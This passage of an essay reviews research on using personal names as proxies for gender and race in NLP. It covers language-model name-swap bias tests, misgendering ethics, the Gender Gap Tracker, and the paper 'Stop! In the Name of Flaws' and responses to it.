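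The simplest name swap gave no information about rankings. When the researchers gave a model four copies of one application under different names, it ranked them as tied every time. It did the same when the copies differed only in a detail such as the applicant's hobby. The instructions allowed ties, so this was a reasonable answer. When the researchers asked the purpose of such comparisons, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time.

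To get usable rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to give the candidates applications of different quality. With these applications, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least about as large as any difference between groups. They also note that the models may not have recognized what the names were meant to indicate. This is plausible because the names came from Elder and Hayes's database, and GPT-5.2 inferred "Black" from only 8.6 percent of the prompts with Black-associated first names that Tonneau and colleagues took from the same database.

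Bhetwal and colleagues, who published a month later, did find consistent name bias. In their fill-in-the-blank test, which produced 300,000 answers, all five small open models for which they report results tended to choose women's names over men's and popular names over rarer ones. Their statistical analysis also shows a preference for names associated with white people in three of the models and for names associated with older people in four, although they write that every model had both preferences.

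The order of the names mattered far more than any of this. The odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second, while a name's gender changed the odds by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Forcing a model to choose between two names, with nothing else to distinguish them, probably brings out weak associations that disappear when the model has a whole résumé to judge. If so, the two studies don't contradict each other, but the forced choice doesn't reliably show how a model would treat real applicants.

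### What counts as bias

Some of what Bhetwal and colleagues call age bias is sensible guessing. In one of their sentences, a person has just celebrated a 45th birthday, and the model must choose between a name popular in the 1980s and one popular in the 2010s. The older name is the better answer. Preferring older names is a problem only where age should not matter, as in choosing a company director.

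Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues made a broader version of this complaint in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020). They reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in NLP and found that the researchers' reasons for studying it were often vague or inconsistent. They urged researchers to explain which behaviour is harmful, in what way, and to whom. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach drew on construct validity to argue that researchers should test the assumptions that link a concept such as fairness to what they measure. A name-swap test makes at least two such assumptions: that the names represent the groups and that a difference in the answers amounts to bias.

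Gautam made a parallel argument about pronouns in *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024), which re-examined a popular set of test sentences called Winogender Schemas. Each sentence mentions two people, such as a cashier and a customer, and a program must work out which of them a pronoun refers to. The original test used "he" and "she" as a proxy for men and women, and compared programs' mistakes with the numbers of men and women in each occupation. It treated all forms of a pronoun as equivalent, but only 4 of its 120 sentence templates used forms like "him" and "her" as objects. *WinoPron* has 120 templates for each grammatical case, and it showed that bias could differ between "him" and "his", although a measure of gender bias should not depend on which form of the same pronoun appears.

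*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* cites both general critiques, applies them to names, and adds evidence about naming practices that neither contains. It also gives researchers a practical question to settle before they begin: are they studying names or "people, via their names"? The paper does not measure how much the answer affects test results. Tonneau et al. and Weeber et al., who both cite it, have since shown that conclusions about a group can change or even reverse when researchers replace names with another cue.

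## The ethical argument and the recommendations

A researcher who assigns someone the wrong gender has made a measurement error and may also have harmed that person. Gautam and colleagues define harm broadly, as a setback to someone's interests, and begin their ethical argument with misgendering. Tools that infer gender from names often misgender trans people and have no label for non-binary people. Gautam and colleagues consider this psychologically harmful and disrespectful of people's dignity and autonomy.

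Lockhart and colleagues argue that inferring gender from names can violate people's autonomy. Some people choose an androgynous name or publish under their initials so that readers can't assign them a gender, and a tool that assigns one anyway overrides that decision. The researchers also cite work that links misgendering to poorer health and to violence, and a study in which people considered misgendering by an algorithm more harmful than by another person.

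Much of the research on misgendering concerns people who know it has happened to them. An author whom a researcher counts under the wrong gender in a table of totals will probably never find out. The objection in that case has to be that assigning a gender without asking is disrespectful. This will be less persuasive to someone who judges research purely by its consequences than to someone who thinks people should have a say in how others classify them.

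The errors also fall mostly on people who are already marginalized, such as non-binary, Black and Filipino scholars. Gautam and colleagues add that the categories are often American or European. "African American" makes little sense as a label for someone in Ghana, and many cultures recognize more than two genders. A list of names drawn from US records may also leave out English words such as Billboard or Pray, which some people in China use as names.

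People who share a name can suffer from stereotypes too. Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, and a language system that has learned this association might work less well for people named Kevin.

The last step in the argument is about power. Researchers choose the categories and decide who belongs in them, while the people they classify have little say. Vogel and Jurafsky published their gender labels alongside the names of NLP authors. Mohammad later reused the labels, as did Van Buskirk and colleagues. According to Gautam and colleagues, such data sets misgender some scientists in the field and list some under names they no longer use, leaving those scientists to find the mistakes and ask for corrections.

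### What a more accurate tool would fix

A more accurate tool would misgender fewer people and miss fewer Black authors. It would probably need data beyond names, because Lockhart and colleagues and Van Buskirk and colleagues both conclude that existing tools are close to the limit of what names can reveal. Adding a third gender label would not help much, since no set of names identifies non-binary people.

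Under the heading "Errors cause harms", Gautam and colleagues warn that a state could use names to find members of a persecuted ethnic or religious group. More accurate labels would make this danger worse, and an error might even protect someone. The warning is therefore an objection to building and sharing the tools, and to publishing lists of labelled people. It has much less force against publishing a percentage.

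The objections about consent and power do not depend on accuracy. Even a tool that classified everyone correctly would do so without asking them, using categories that someone else chose.

### The Gender Gap Tracker

Gautam worked on one of the projects that the paper criticizes. *The Gender Gap Tracker* (Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues, including Gautam, 2021) describes software that downloads the daily output of seven English-language Canadian news sites, extracts the quotations and counts the men and women quoted. The team built the tracker with Informed Opinions, a non-profit that promotes women's voices in the media, and hoped that publishing the figures every day would push editors to quote more women, much as a step counter encourages people to walk.

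Between October 2018 and September 2020, women made up 29 percent of the people quoted. The software looked up people's names in online services to find their gender. Torabi Asr and colleagues themselves called the usual reliance on name lists "problematic", because it assumes that gender is binary and that names predict it accurately. They added an "other" category and did not publish labels for individuals.

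Gautam and colleagues acknowledge these precautions but consider them only a partial fix. The services still used binary gender, and the team corrected mistakes by hand, typically for famous non-binary people. A non-binary person whom nobody on the team recognized would presumably have remained misclassified.

The tracker also illustrates why researchers use names. Informed Opinions had earlier analysed 1,467 stories and broadcast segments by hand, and the Global Media Monitoring Project, which relies on volunteers in 110 countries, repeats its count only every five years. No team could ask everyone quoted in seven news outlets about their gender every day.

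### What the paper permits

Gautam and colleagues grade the uses of names by whether the research is about names, imaginary people or real people:

- It is acceptable to study which concepts a model associates with a name, such as Madeleine with kindness. It is also acceptable to show that a model associates Marius with being male, and that people make the same association.
- It is "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about groups from imaginary people, for example about gender bias from a model's treatment of invented people whom the researcher assumes to be women. This does not violate anyone's autonomy, but the authors think it reinforces popular assumptions about names and identity.
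- Results about real people are unacceptable if they rest "solely" on the idea that names reliably indicate who someone is. Papers by people called Madeleine and Marius can't show how well women are represented in NLP unless someone asks those authors about their gender.

The middle verdict applies to most of the bias tests in the previous section. "Stop! In the Name of Flaws" objects to these tests on cultural grounds. The finding that different cues can give different results is also a practical reason for caution.

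### The guiding questions

The guiding questions fall under four themes. The first is whether a study concerns names or people. Researchers studying names have to define what counts as a name. For example, a researcher measuring how often the name Cloud occurs in a model's training data must distinguish it from the ordinary word "cloud", and could check a sample by hand.

For studies of people, "Stop! In the Name of Flaws" adopts Weitman's rule that researchers may draw conclusions about the groups who gave the names, but not about the people who bear them. A list of researchers' first names is therefore evidence about which names their parents' generation liked, and much weaker evidence about the researchers. The paper also permits studies of how people who read or hear a name perceive its bearer.

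The questions about context cover where and when the names, the people and the categories come from, whether the researchers measure their error against self-reported data, and whether the study needs to process names by computer at all. Interviews or case studies may answer a question about identity better, and they let people describe themselves.

On harms and power, "Stop! In the Name of Flaws" recommends that researchers ask who could be hurt and how to prevent it. If a method leaves people out, they should change it, not just mention the omission under "limitations". The paper also distinguishes describing from prescribing. Showing that a model's associations with names match those of some group of people is different from saying that they should match, which turns a common assumption into a standard. Researchers who appeal to the social good should ask whose good they mean.

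The final theme is refusal. After working through the other questions, researchers should ask whether the study is still worth doing, and remember that they can decide not to do it.

### Counting the women at a conference

Suppose the organizers of a conference with 1,000 authors want to know how many are women. They are interested in the people rather than their names, and in how those people identify rather than how others see them. By the paper's standards, names alone cannot provide this count. The table applies the questions to this case and to some related studies.

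| Design | What it measures | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Label every author by name and report the share of women | How people usually gender the authors' names | No |
| Ask every author, with the option not to answer | Self-identified gender of those who answer | Yes |
| Label authors by name, then correct the total with a random sample of self-reports | Self-identified gender of all authors | Unclear |
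| Ask readers to guess authors' genders and compare citations | Perceived gender | Yes |
| Study which first names were popular with the authors' parents | Naming habits of a generation | Yes |

Asking authors their gender is the obvious choice, because the organizers are already in contact with all of them, but a survey can mislead if one group replies more often than another. If 300 of the authors are women and 700 are men, and half of the women but only 30 percent of the men reply, the organizers will hear from 150 women and 210 men. They would then report that 42 percent of their authors are women when the true figure is 30 percent, and a count based on names could easily have been more accurate. The 14 percent response rate in Lockhart and colleagues' survey makes this a realistic worry. Putting the question on the registration form would probably help.

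The third design combines both sources. Suppose a tool labels 250 authors as women and 750 as men. The organizers choose 100 people at random from each group and ask for their gender, and everyone replies. 90 of those labeled as women are women, and so are 10 of those labeled as men. Applying these rates to the full groups gives an estimate of 0.9 × 250 + 0.1 × 750 = 300 women, which is the correct number. Using names alone gave 250.

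The names contribute less to this result than it may seem. A plain random sample of 200 authors would also give the right answer on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 2.9 percentage points. Using the labels reduces this to about 2.2. The organizers must decide whether this gain justifies labelling 1,000 people without their consent.

### The case for counting anyway

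Mohammad argues that measuring a gender gap is a crucial step towards closing it, and that a lack of separate data on women leads to worse outcomes for them. The study of NLP papers found that the share of women among authors had not improved since 2006. Women's share of first-author papers was 30 percent among authors in their first year of publishing and 27.4 percent among those in their sixth. Mohammad suggests that graduate school may hold back women's productivity more than men's.

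Nobody could have noticed such a pattern without data on gender. However, a difference of 2.6 points is small enough that label errors could account for part of it, if the mix of names changes with experience. The value of a count depends on its accuracy, so the paper's objections about validity still apply to this defence.

Van Buskirk and colleagues describe a tension between exposing inequality in a population and misgendering individuals, and find compelling arguments on both sides. They accept the method only if it is open-source, non-profit and transparent, uses open data, and can be adapted to particular cultures. They think research should eventually move towards pronouns, surveys and other information that people provide about themselves.

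Gök and Macmillan (2026) make the strongest recent argument from feasibility in *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*. They used names to infer the gender and country of origin of 535,456 researchers at 155 British institutions, then calculated the diversity of 1,848 communities, each made up of one subject at one institution. They accept that self-identification is the most valid way to measure identity but consider it "not feasible" at this scale. They published figures only for communities, partly because releasing individual labels could misrepresent people without their consent.

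Their argument is convincing for the small communities but not for the national total. A random sample of a few thousand researchers would be enough to estimate the share of women in the country. But the median community has 231 members, and estimating its share of women with a margin of error of five percentage points would require answers from about 140 of them. Repeating this almost 2,000 times would be a huge undertaking.

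It is also hard to know how accurate the inferred figures are. Gök and Macmillan estimated that 39.4 percent of the researchers were women, while the official share among academic staff was 47.0 percent. They attribute the difference to their data including doctoral students and others who publish but are not employed as academics. This is plausible, but their comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from inferring gender from names. The official statistics also show that British universities already record the sex of their staff. However, individual records are not openly available or consistently linked to publications, so access to data is as much of an obstacle as the number of people.

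Gautam and colleagues would probably reply that they reject counts that help women at the expense of trans and non-binary people. But they do not estimate the harm of not counting, some of which would fall on women. Their opponents have little evidence that counting leads to change. The share of women quoted in the tracker's news outlets rose from 27 to 31 percent in two years, but its developers attribute some of the increase to the many women who were public health officers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The developers also mention journalists who improved their balance by tracking their own sources, but journalists can ask the people they interview for their gender.

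### A stricter line than Lockhart's

Lockhart and colleagues, whose survey supplies much of the paper's evidence, reach a less restrictive conclusion. *What's in a Name?*, a plain-language account of the survey by the same team, describes name-based inference as having "both advantages and limitations". Their study recommends five principles:

1. Refuse when inference is not justified. Researchers do not usually guess sexuality or disability from names, however useful the information would be.
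2. Use names to study how others perceive people, not how people identify.
3. Adapt the method to a particular population, using expert knowledge of it.
4. Restrict the analysis to groups for which the method is accurate.
5. Report only totals or averages, and check their accuracy and bias in the population being studied.

Gautam and colleagues agree with the first two, and the third is compatible with their rules in at least one case. In the Indonesian regency of Indramayu, parents' choice between Javanese, Indonesian and Arabic names is a strong signal of how religious they are. A study that uses children's names to measure the religiosity of parents as a group follows Weitman's rule.

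The fourth principle is harder to reconcile with the paper, because the groups for which names are poor proxies are often the ones the authors want research to include. The fifth allows some uses of names that the paper seems to forbid. Lockhart and colleagues would accept a name-based estimate of the share of men among sociology authors, because their survey measured the estimate's error and found that it overcounts men, but they would not accept using the same name-based labels to compare individuals in a statistical model.

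"Stop! In the Name of Flaws" is not quite consistent on this point. It calls any attempt to infer someone's identity from a name "simply unacceptable". Yet it also tells researchers to quantify their error with self-reported data and dismisses results that lack this check, which implies that results with it may deserve attention. The advice about self-reported data would have little purpose if it applied only to the uses the paper permits. For example, researchers studying how readers perceive the name Madeleine should check their results by asking more readers, since it doesn't matter how any actual Madeleine identifies. A strict ban would also have prevented Lockhart and colleagues from testing the tools on their respondents.

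The ban is most workable if read as covering only labels for individuals and conclusions drawn from names alone. The word "solely" in the authors' third verdict supports this reading. It would allow the corrected count of conference authors, and there would be a case for methods such as BIRDiE, which estimate differences between groups without deciding anyone's race. But the authors never say so, and elsewhere they write that inclusive analyses are possible only when researchers stop using names as a proxy for individuals' gender or race.

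### How researchers have used the advice

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) adopted part of Gautam and colleagues' approach. They asked five language models to speak as members of 15 demographic groups and compared several ways of indicating the group. Citing Gautam and colleagues, they avoided first names, which can misgender people and exclude those who are non-binary. They indicated gender with the titles Mr., Ms. and the gender-neutral Mx., which allowed them to represent non-binary people.

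Lutz and colleagues continued to indicate race with surnames, and their results supported this choice. When they described a person explicitly as Hispanic, the models sometimes switched from English to another language. In the most extreme case, 98.8 percent of one model's self-descriptions for Hispanic people were in another language, compared with 0.0 percent when the same type of prompt used a title and surname. Prompts with surnames also produced fewer stereotypes overall. But the models did not always respond to surnames as intended. For example, a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American, was described as a history enthusiast from Paris. They conclude that names are "potentially useful but ethically fraught".

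The advice has had less visible influence on studies of real people. Gök and Macmillan do not cite the paper, though they cite Lockhart and colleagues and follow their recommendation to report only aggregate figures. They tell users in a note that the data do not capture non-binary researchers, which is the kind of solution Gautam and colleagues hoped to replace.
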